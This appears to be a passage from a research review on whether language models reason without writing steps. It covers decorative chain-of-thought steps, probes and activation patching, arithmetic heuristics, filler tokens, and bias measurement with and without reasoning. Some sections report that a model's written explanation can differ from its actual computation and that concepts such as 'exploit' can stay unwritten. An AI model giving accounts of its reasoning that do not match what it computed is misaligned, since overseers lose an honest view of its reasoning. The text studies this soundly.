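A chain of thought can matter as a whole while many of its sentences do nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by altering the text. For a given step, they slightly change its numbers, apply Lanham and colleagues' early-answering method right after it, and record the probability of the answer that the full chain led to. They do this with the preceding steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. The first comparison tests whether the step is necessary and the second whether it is enough by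 itself. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|p_{\text{intact, step}} - p_{\text{intact, altered}}| + |p_{\text{altered, step}} - p_{\text{altered, altered}}|\,\right)$$

The first subscript describes the preceding steps and the second describes the step itself. For example, a sentence might check an earlier result. With intact context, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 if the check is intact and 0.93 if it isn't. With altered context, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10. The model evidently can use the check when the earlier steps are altered, which a test of necessity alone would have missed. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21.

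The researchers call steps with very low scores "decorative". On competition problems from MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These steps were scattered among high-scoring ones, and some were self-checks. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

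A near-zero score isn't enough to show that a step is decorative. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early step in a hard problem may score near zero because the model can't yet answer either way. The step may still be essential to everything that follows. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher, which is consistent with this explanation. On easy problems, the model may be sure of the answer from the question alone, in which case every step looks decorative.

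A pruning experiment shows that the ranking is still useful. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy on MATH, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Part of this difference may come from the model copying a result already stated in the chain, since high-scoring steps tend to come late, where the result often appears. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on pruned chains. Their table shows that its average reasoning length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. They report a cut of 66%, which seems to be the share of tokens that remained.

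They then return to steering, this time to control whether a model uses a particular step. They subtract the average activation at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps, and add the resulting vector to the tokens of a step whose numbers they have altered. If a model that had ignored the altered step now gives a wrong answer, they infer that steering made it use the step. They also subtract the vector from altered steps that had caused wrong answers, to see whether the correct answer returns. They report that steering can make models both use and disregard steps, and that the same vector direction also works on other datasets. The recovered answers are stronger evidence than the induced errors, because steering that merely damages the network can easily make a right answer wrong but will seldom correct a wrong one.

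## Is what remains a calculation or a shortcut?

Suppose an ablation has worked, and a model that writes no steps still completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. It may have recalled the ending of a nearly identical sentence from training. Or it may have a loose association between Dallas and Austin, which would also lead it to answer "Austin" to many other questions about Dallas. All three routes produce the same output, but only the first involves several unwritten steps.

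Researchers have three tests for telling a calculation from a shortcut. The first, probing, checks whether an intermediate value, here the name of the state, is present in the model's activations. The researcher records activations on many questions and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read the value from them. The second test checks whether the model uses the value by changing it, for example by replacing the activations for Texas with those for California. If the model then answers "Sacramento", the answer depends on the state. The third test alters surface features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the premises. This should hardly affect a model that calculates, but it may cause a shortcut to fail.

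Presence, use and generality can come apart, and in the studies below they often do.

### One architecture, two ways of adding up

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained small transformers on problems such as a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, and had them give the last variable's value without writing any steps. Training from scratch let them control what the models had seen. They dropped test problems whose opening steps, beyond the first, also appeared in training, so correct answers are unlikely to come from recall. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so the count returns to 0 after 22.

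In one training set, the premises always came in the order of the calculation. A model trained on up to five steps solved 100% of new problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out how. In the problem a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d, the value of d is 15. Changing the first two steps to a=4+1, d=a+10 changes a but leaves d at 15, while changing them to a=4+1, d=a+4 makes d 9. When the researchers copied in activations from the altered problems, the effect on the answer faded after the second step if d was still 15, and persisted if d had changed. The activations there evidently carry the value of d, not just the numbers that produced it, which is good evidence that the model calculates d as an intermediate step.

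The other training set contained the same kind of problems but with the premises shuffled, and the model trained on it behaved very differently. The example above shows why. Working step by step gives a = 6 + 2 = 8, b = 8 − 3 = 5 and c = 4 + 5 = 9. A model can also get 9 by ignoring the variables and combining the numbers with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second premise is changed to b=3−a, the correct values are a = 8, b = 3 − 8 = −5 (which is 18 modulo 23) and c = 4 + 18 = 22, but combining the numbers as before still gives 9. Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything that went into it, so a model can no longer rely on the signs as written.

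Accuracy fell where this shortcut would fail. These are the shuffled-order model's results when the test premises came in forward order:

| Length of problem | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 steps | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, the model was about as accurate as random guessing among the 23 answers, which would succeed 4.3% of the time. The model trained on ordered premises was nearly as accurate on seven-step problems with many subtracted variables as on those with none. The architecture can therefore handle these subtractions, and the other model's failure comes from what it learned.

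Accuracy alone doesn't show that the model calculates the answer, though. Its wrong answers are more informative. If it usually answers 9 when the correct answer is 22, it is following the shortcut, but if its errors are spread over all 23 numbers, it is guessing.

The paper's title also overstates its results, since the first model did compute intermediate values. Lin and colleagues point out that this model never had to look up a variable, because each one came from the line above. The model carried out real steps, but its procedure depended on the format and would presumably fail on shuffled lines. Even the shuffled-order model had to do a sum to get 9, though that sum ignored part of the problem.

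The researchers then gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and told them to answer directly. They kept every intermediate value between 0 and 22 so that the models didn't need modular arithmetic. One such problem would be a=6+2, b=12−a, c=4+b, where the answer is 8 and the shortcut gives 0. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. The order of the premises mattered much less.

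These models date from 2024, so their results provide little evidence about what current models can do without writing. Lin and colleagues also excluded answers that contained written reasoning, which may have made the remaining sample easier, for the reasons given earlier. The large models' accuracy pattern resembles the small model's, but this is only indirect evidence that they use the same mechanism, because nobody examined their internals.

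### Looking for steps in the wrong place

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) examines the activations of two models on problems of the form E=8, D=E−5, C=D+2, B=C+5, A=B−1, where the values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. One model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was told to answer directly. The other was a Mistral 7B model that other researchers had trained to work without written steps by gradually removing them. For each layer and each step, Yu trained a linear probe on 1,600 problems to read that step's value from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

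In Mistral, the values appeared one after another in successive layers. On longer problems each step came later, and with five steps the model ran out of layers. In Qwen, the probes found the first value and the final answer, but on longer problems they found hardly any of the values in between. Yu suggests that Qwen guesses from experience instead of reasoning.

He then altered the surface of the problems by reversing the order of the lines or dividing every number by ten. This table gives the percentage of correct answers:

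| Steps | Qwen: original | Reversed | Divided by ten | Mistral: original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Mistral, the model whose intermediate steps a probe could detect, was by far the more fragile. It had learned a procedure for one format, much like Lin and colleagues' ordered-premise model. Finding steps with a probe therefore doesn't guarantee that the procedure works in general. The comparison can't show that calculating in steps makes a model fragile, because the two models also differ in size and training.

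Qwen's results also give a reason to doubt that its steps were missing. No problem in this set subtracts a variable, so Qwen could have just added the signed numbers: 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9. That sum is the same in any order, yet reversing the lines cut Qwen's five-step accuracy from 65% to 15%. This drop makes more sense if Qwen normally works out each value as it reads the corresponding line. With the lines reversed, the starting value comes last, so the model has to fit every step into the layers at the last few positions.

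If that is right, the intermediate values were at the ends of the earlier lines, where Lin and colleagues found them in their ordered-premise model. Yu's probes read only the last token, which comes after the question and an instruction about answer format. By then, the model may need only the final value. Running the same probes at the end of every line could test this explanation.

A probe can fail for other reasons too. Yu ran Qwen with its weights rounded to 4 bits and averaged its layers in pairs, either of which could blur a weak signal. He had about 80 training examples for each of 20 possible values, which is few for activations with thousands of numbers. The probes still detected the first and last values clearly under the same conditions, so these limits can't have made the method fail entirely. A linear probe also can't detect a value that the network stores in a more complicated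 form. So a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, with that much data, didn't find the value in that place.

### A readable value may be unused

Successful probe results also need careful interpretation. If the activations contain 8 and 5, a flexible enough probe can learn to subtract them and output 3, even if the model never subtracts them. Researchers use simple probes to reduce this risk. But even a value the model did compute may have no effect on its answer.

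Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tracked how small transformers learn implicit reasoning during training. They trained the models on abstract facts that work like "Ana's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is the hospital", together with two-step questions like "Who is Ana's mother's employer?", where the intermediate value is Beth. The models first memorised the training examples. They then learned to answer new questions that combined facts they had already met in other two-step questions. Much later, they could also answer questions whose first step used a fact they had only seen on its own.

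To find where a model stored the intermediate value, the researchers copied activations from one question into another. Suppose they take the activation at "mother" in the question about Ana and insert it in the same place in "Where was Carl's brother born?" If that activation represents Beth, the model should give Beth's birthplace. This is a demanding test because damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce that particular answer, which is correct for neither original question. Copying activations worked mainly in the middle layers at the token for the first relation, and almost never worked in a model that was still memorising.

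Yet Ye and colleagues could already read the right intermediate value from the model's activations 92% of the time in the memorising phase. They used the logit lens, which treats an activation in the middle of the network as if it were the final one and lists the words it would produce. The activations contained Beth's name, but the model couldn't use it to answer a new question.

They also argue that readability doesn't explain why, in the middle phase, a model could use some facts for the first step and not others. With the lens alone, 99% of intermediate values were readable from the usable facts and 81% from the others. When they ran the activation through the rest of the network before reading the result, the figures were 99.9% and 98.6%. So their claim that readability did not differ significantly holds only for the second measure.

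As training went on, accuracy rose and the activations for Beth came to point in similar directions whichever question had led to her. The researchers think the second step needs this consistency but that consistency isn't enough. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a correlation. They also tried to encourage a model to store intermediate values in a form the lens could read, but the model soon stopped using that form during training. A model can therefore use a value that isn't easy to read.

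These models did learn to reason in two steps, but only when the second fact had been used as the second step of a training question. Suppose a model had learned that Beth is Ana's mother and who Beth's employer is. If no training question used Beth's employer as its second step, the model couldn't answer "Who is Ana's mother's employer?" Someone who tested the model only on such questions might conclude that it never takes two steps.

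### Subtraction by many small rules

A single subtraction such as 226 − 68 has no named intermediate value to look for, but a model can still carry it out in very different ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models do such arithmetic without written steps. They used activation patching to find the individual neurons involved, which are units inside a layer's feed-forward part. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations.

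Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Others respond to properties of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Together, such rules can pick out an exact answer that none could alone. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (Only the range comes from the paper.) The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158, the correct answer, leaves a remainder of 2.

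To test whether the rules produce the answers, the researchers sorted the important neurons by type and switched them off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted that type's rule, and by less on other problems. When the researchers chose neurons whose rules applied to each problem, removing a few lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the rules to produce its answers, and that the rules don't just describe its behavior.

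The types themselves are less certain. The researchers defined them from activation patterns and counted a neuron as following a rule if its overlap with the rule passed a threshold of 0.6. By that standard they could classify 91% of the important neurons. Their explanation of the model's mistakes is also incomplete. Problems that Llama got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than problems it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker. All the models also treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes column-by-column subtraction difficult. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

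High accuracy in an ablation study doesn't rule out heuristics. Llama's rules are heuristics because each uses only a few features of the input. They aren't obviously shortcuts, because together they give the right answer to most problems, and the Llama study doesn't identify an irrelevant feature that causes them to fail.

### Steps and shortcuts in the same answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced paths from input to output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as "Texas" or "say a capital". For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others, then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

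On the Dallas prompt, the map led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state as an intermediate step, but they found that it also used shortcut reasoning on the same prompt.

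An answer may therefore come from both calculation and a shortcut, so measuring how much each contributes would be more useful than asking which one produced it. For example, a researcher could suppress the Texas features and measure how likely "Austin" remains. If "Austin" is still the most likely answer, the shortcut is enough by itself.

The same model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This looks much like the rules for ranges and remainders in Llama, but it has so few parts that it also looks like a sensible method. Whether to call it an algorithm or a pair of heuristics depends partly on the level of detail at which one examines it.

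The memorised fact can also be part of a longer calculation. In a list of academic references, the model used it to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could find by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. In the map for (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 and also feed a path that uses 9 to reach 27. The researchers say this map suggests a general strategy. So a model can look up each step and still link the steps in a real calculation.

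Asking the model how it got its answer can't replace this work, because its explanation may not match its computation. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the map of that prompt showed the same parallel paths as before.

The examples also make the method look more successful than it is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Their results show that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes unwritten intermediate steps on some questions, but not how often it does, so we can't use them to determine what produced the surviving answers in someone else's ablation.

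### Filler tokens and the amount of computation

The amount of computation a model can do without a chain of thought varies, because even meaningless tokens, such as the rows of dots described earlier, give it more positions at which to compute.

The transformers in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, the 2024 paper by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, needed suitable training to benefit from dots, and Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit in a large model without it. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tried again with newer models and several kinds of filler, including spaces, line breaks and dashes. They placed the filler just before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the options directly, so the models had no opportunity to write any reasoning. These are the accuracies on ARC, a set of school science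 questions, with different numbers of spaces:

| Spaces added | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 78.6% | 95.2% |
| 64 | 53.0% | 80.3% | 95.1% |
| 256 | 52.9% | 81.0% | 95.2% |
| 1,024 | – | 71.8% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | – | 25.7% | 36.8% |

The smallest model, SmolLM2, gained about ten points, and 12.4 with the best filler. The largest gained at most two correct answers out of 1,172, with 16 spaces. Gemma 3 4B did slightly worse with most numbers of spaces. Since the researchers tried six kinds of filler in many quantities, some of the small improvements are probably luck, but SmolLM2's gain is too big for that.

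It is harder to say whether SmolLM2 used the extra positions to work on the questions. Jang and colleagues show cases where a Gemma model's filler positions attend to important words in the question and, in later layers, to the correct option. That fits their explanation, but attention to a word doesn't show what the network does with it. A small model may also favour a particular answer letter, and the filler might only weaken that bias. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help separate these explanations. The paper's maths results are less relevant because the prompts in those tests included written solutions.

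Filler tokens can help a model do more computations in parallel. They can't lengthen a chain of steps that depend on each other because, unlike a written subtotal, they carry no intermediate result back to the lower layers.

These results affect how researchers should set up an ablation. In the bicycle example, a longer description gives the model more positions at which to work on the price, even if the extra sentences contain nothing useful. So two non-thinking prompts of different lengths may differ in how much unwritten computation they allow, as well as in wording. Researchers should keep the lengths equal where they can. If the behaviour might depend on length, they can add different amounts of filler and check whether the behaviour changes.

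### Unwritten concepts beside a written chain

Models also do unwritten processing while they write their reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) looks for it in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model that played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, which the model had to work out from the history of play.

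The written reasoning clearly affected the model's answers. The researchers stopped it after each sentence and asked the model which strategy it faced and what it would do. The model recognised an always-cooperating opponent in 2% of cases before any reasoning and in 88% by the end of its chain. Reasoning didn't always help, though. Against tit-for-tat, an opponent that copies the model's previous move, the average probability of choosing the best action fell from 0.71 to 0.35 over the chain.

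They also searched the activations for ideas missing from the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. In one round, "exploit" ranked among the lens's top words 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In 74% of rounds across all the games, words about exploitation appeared in the lens's top 20 but never in the written chain, and the same was true of words about punishment in 71% of rounds. Punishment words were more common against opponents that defected at random or in response to the model's moves than against those that always cooperated or always defected.

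Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes uses such unwritten concepts in its reasoning, but so far they have only read the concepts out. Ye and colleagues' study showed that a concept can be readable without affecting the answer. Appearing in the top 20 is also a generous standard when the lens produces a new list at every token of a long chain, and a prompt about defecting may put punishment on the list whether or not it affects the decision. The differences between opponents are more persuasive, but the written chains also differed between opponents.

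The researchers propose removing these concepts from the activations in future work. An ablation study would benefit from doing this both with and without the chain of thought. If suppressing the idea of exploitation made the model defect less often in both conditions, the same unwritten concept would be influencing its decisions whether or not it reasoned in writing.

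## Measuring the deviations that survive

After an ablation removes a model's written reasoning, the researcher has to decide whether its answers are biased, how strongly, and whether the bias has changed. These judgments depend on a norm, a standard for how the model should have answered.

### Choosing a norm and building the items

If a question has a correct answer, correctness can be the norm. A used bicycle has no correct price, but the norm can be that its stock number shouldn't affect the price the model gives. A researcher can test this without knowing what the bicycle is worth by writing two versions of the question, a control and a treatment, that differ only in the stock number. If the average answers differ, the model has departed from the norm.

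Human behaviour can also serve as the norm, and a model can rank very differently by this norm than by task success. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, had eight models learn simple video games whose rules they had to work out by playing. DeepSeek V4-Flash solved 59% of the levels, more than six of the other seven models, but it was the least like people in the number of steps it needed for its first win on each level.

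The model also has to be able to meet the norm. A deviation caused by not knowing a rule will survive the ablation, because the model will break the rule with or without reasoning.

The researcher then runs both versions of every item with reasoning on and off, which gives four conditions. In the bicycle example, the high stock number raised the average price from 300 to 360 euros with reasoning and from 300 to 370 without it, so the shift was 10 euros larger without reasoning. The control versions are essential because if they had averaged 310 euros without reasoning, the shift would have been 60 euros in both modes, and the higher treatment price would only have meant that the model names higher prices when it doesn't reason.

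### From answers to a score

Many studies have the model choose a point on a scale. Kraishan scores the shift on such an item as

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average option numbers in the treatment and control versions, and $n-1$ is the length of a scale with $n$ options. $k$ is +1 if the bias leads people to choose higher options and −1 if it leads them to choose lower ones. On an 11-point scale with $\mu_T = 6.5$, $\mu_C = 5.0$ and $k = +1$, the score is 1.5/10 = 0.15, which means the irrelevant feature moved the average answer by 15% of the scale in the direction it moves people. A negative score means the model's average answer moved the other way.

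The control mean limits how large the score can be. If the control mean is 10 on a scale from 1 to 11, a treatment that pushes answers up can raise them by at most one point, a score of 0.10. If the score falls when the model reasons, this may be only because reasoning raised the control answers and left less room above them.

Kraishan also uses the magnitude, $|s|$, to measure susceptibility in either direction. Two items that shift by +0.20 and −0.20 average zero on the signed score but 0.20 in magnitude. However, random variation increases the magnitude on average. Suppose the treatment has no effect, the model answers each version ten times on an 11-point scale, and its answers have a standard deviation of one point. The two means will still differ by chance, and the average magnitude will be about 0.036. With a standard deviation of two points, it will be about 0.071. Reasoning that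 only makes answers more variable can therefore appear to make a model more biased. One remedy is to use half the answers to find the direction of each shift and the other half to measure its size in that direction.

### Probabilities and written answers are different readouts

The means in the formula can come from answers that the model writes or from the probabilities it gives to the first answer token. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, the mean is

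$$\mu = \sum_i i\,p_i$$

This is the average that a very large number of one-token answers would approach. Probabilities can therefore reveal a shift that a single written answer would not show because the most likely answer stays the same.

The two readouts can differ more seriously than that. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, described earlier, next-token probabilities contained a signal that was absent from the written answers. If an experiment measures probabilities without reasoning and written answers with it, the change of readout could therefore produce a difference that looks as if reasoning had destroyed the model's knowledge.

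Using the same readout in both modes avoids this problem, but it takes more work with reasoning on. The probabilities after a chain of thought depend on what that chain concluded, so the researcher has to sample many chains and average the results.

### Why more calls can't replace more items

Kraishan made 12,350 calls to models, but the sample size for most of his conclusions is 30 or 5. Asking a model about the same vignette ten times gives a better measurement of how it responds to that vignette, but no information about other vignettes, which a claim about anchoring in general also covers.

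Suppose the true shift varies between items with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the researcher measures each item's shift with an error of $e$. With $m$ items, the standard error of the average shift is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + e^2}{m}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.10 and ten answers per version give an error $e$ of 0.05. With five items, the standard error is 0.050. Collecting 1,000 answers per version cuts $e$ to 0.005, but the standard error only to 0.045. Using 20 items with the original ten answers per version cuts the standard error to 0.025. Running the same five items on more models doesn't help either, because it adds no new scenarios.

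Treating each call as an independent observation leaves out most of the variation between items, so the p-value can be tiny for an effect that depends on one odd vignette. Kraishan avoids this by averaging each item's results before testing.

### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan took 30 vignettes about management decisions from an existing benchmark, with five for each of six biases. Besides anchoring, these were:

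- framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses
- loss aversion, in which losses count for more than equal gains
- escalation of commitment, in which people continue with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it
- availability, in which things seem likelier when examples come to mind easily
- confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already believe.

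He fixed the set before querying any models. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times. The reasoning models did so at several requested limits on thinking tokens.

He then compared the magnitude of the shifts with and without reasoning in each family. It was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without for GPT-5.1, 0.275 and 0.249 for DeepSeek, and 0.301 and 0.287 for Qwen. Claude's shifts were also larger with reasoning. Averaged over the four families, the magnitude was 0.031 higher with reasoning (p = .157).

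The Claude and GPT-5.1 contrasts are cleaner because they hold the weights constant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.024 to +0.088 for Claude and from −0.014 to +0.140 for GPT-5.1, so neither shows a reliable change. Kraishan calls these true comparisons with zero deliberation. His token log supports this for the thinking phase, but he doesn't report checking the visible answers for written reasoning steps.

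A p-value of .157 means that if reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. It doesn't show that the magnitudes are equal. To argue for equality, a researcher has to set a limit beforehand on how large a difference can be and still not matter, then show that all the plausible values lie within it. With a limit of 0.05, Kraishan's result would fail this test, because his interval for the pooled difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074.

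The same interval is more informative about the prediction he set out to test, that reasoning reduces bias. Magnitudes without reasoning were about 0.25, and the data fit poorly with any reduction larger than 0.010, or 4%. This is fairly good evidence against a general benefit on these items. But the average could easily hide a benefit confined to one bias. If reasoning had halved anchoring and left the other five biases unchanged, the pooled magnitude would have fallen by only about 0.014.

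### Requested budgets and actual reasoning

Kraishan requested up to four thinking limits from each reasoning model through a service that passes calls on to different providers. He also logged the average number of reasoning tokens that each call used:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
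| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within every limit, though it never came close to the larger ones. For GPT-5.1, the service converts a token limit into an effort level, and the three positive limits all produced the same amount of reasoning. The limits did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. A plot of bias against the requested limits would have been flat for GPT-5.1 from 1,024 tokens upwards because the amount of reasoning didn't change, but a reader might conclude from it that extra reasoning doesn't help.

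Kraishan therefore tested whether magnitude changed with each doubling of the tokens actually used. It didn't change reliably for Claude, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. For GPT-5.1, it rose by 0.008 per doubling, with a p-value of .018 in one analysis and .184 in another. The first analysis lets items differ in their overall level of bias but assumes that reasoning affects them all equally. The second estimates a separate trend for each item, so it is the safer guide to whether the effect would hold for new items. The trend also mostly repeats the comparison between reasoning on and off. On Kraishan's scale, 118 tokens is about seven doublings above zero, so the predicted rise is 0.058, almost the same as the 0.056 difference between GPT-5.1's two modes.

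The signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved further from the human direction as reasoning increased. Over Claude's full range, its score changed by about −0.055. These results come from the first kind of analysis, so the same caution applies. None of the results covers reasoning much longer than 3,400 tokens.

### What five items per bias can't establish

Kraishan also averaged the signed scores for each bias over all models and budgets. The p-values in this table include a correction for testing six biases.

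| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Anchoring is the only bias in the human direction, and it appeared in every model, with scores from +0.11 to +0.20. Framing is reliably reversed. Five items are too few to judge the other four biases. The intervals for escalation and confirmation exclude zero, but they come from resampling the same five items, which tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few. An ordinary interval calculated from Kraishan's test statistic for confirmation bias would include zero, running from about −0.30 to +0.02.

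With only five items, a test that counts how many moved in each direction can't reach the usual 5% threshold, because all five will move the same way about 6% of the time even when a change has no real effect. When Kraishan added an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five items, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of its size. The drop was just short of significance in both this test (p = .063) and the test of the item averages (p = .057).

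Loss aversion also raises a question about the norm. Kraishan says the two versions of an item contain the same information relevant to the decision. He also suggests that someone who simply chose the highest expected value would produce the reversed scores. If so, the two versions aren't equivalent for such a person, and −0.586 may reflect sound decisions.

The framing reversal would be more convincing with a human comparison. Kraishan points out that all seven models lean the same way, which chance in item selection wouldn't explain. But the models all answered the same five items, so an unnoticed feature of the wording or scoring could push them all in one direction. The work that introduced the benchmark found that models mostly behaved as the human biases predict. If people showed the ordinary framing effect on these five items, the items would be an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

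### Stereotypes shrink in some models

Reasoning made a large difference in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The models labelled each word in a list with one of two names or groups, much as in the Straattaal study. In one test, they labelled words about careers and families with "Ben" or "Julia". The score adds the share of career words labelled "Ben" to the share of family words labelled "Julia" and subtracts 1. If the model labels three of seven career words "Ben" and five of seven family words "Julia", the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. Fully stereotyped labelling scores 1, and an even split scores 0. The researchers tested fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each model and condition.

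| Model | Difference between conditions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Separate models: GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking setting | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking setting | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step-by-step prompt | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Only the Claude and Gemini rows show the effect of switching reasoning on or off in the same model. Claude's score fell by 69%, while Gemini's hardly changed. GPT's drop is as large as Claude's, but that row compares o3 with GPT-4.1, which have different weights and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The Llama row keeps the same weights but changes the prompt.

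The effect also depended on the topic. Over all the models, reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most and barely changed the one about skin tone. The paper suggests this is because words such as "dark" and "light" have other meanings that also carry good or bad associations. Ten of the fifteen stereotypes changed significantly, but these tests have 398 degrees of freedom, which means the researchers counted all 400 runs as independent. That is adequate for a claim about these particular word lists, but the sample size for a claim about stereotypes in general is fifteen.

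In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether reasoning weakens all learned associations. They used words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). Without reasoning, the models matched words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones, as expected. Reasoning did not significantly change this (p = .31), and the scores of GPT and Claude rose slightly.

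The paper concludes that the reduction may be specific to social bias, perhaps because developers train models to avoid stereotypes. This is plausible, particularly since the two models with the largest reductions moved in the opposite direction on neutral words. But a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the effects differ. The researchers would have to test the difference between the two changes directly. They also had only one set of neutral words to compare with fifteen sets of social ones.

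### Misplaced trust persists

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure and then gave their own estimate. In one scenario, an analyst puts a company's customer retention at 75%, while the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. The score measures how far the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ moves from the others' average $c$ towards the analyst's figure $a$:

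$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

An estimate of 60.5% gives 14.5/29 = 0.5, or halfway.

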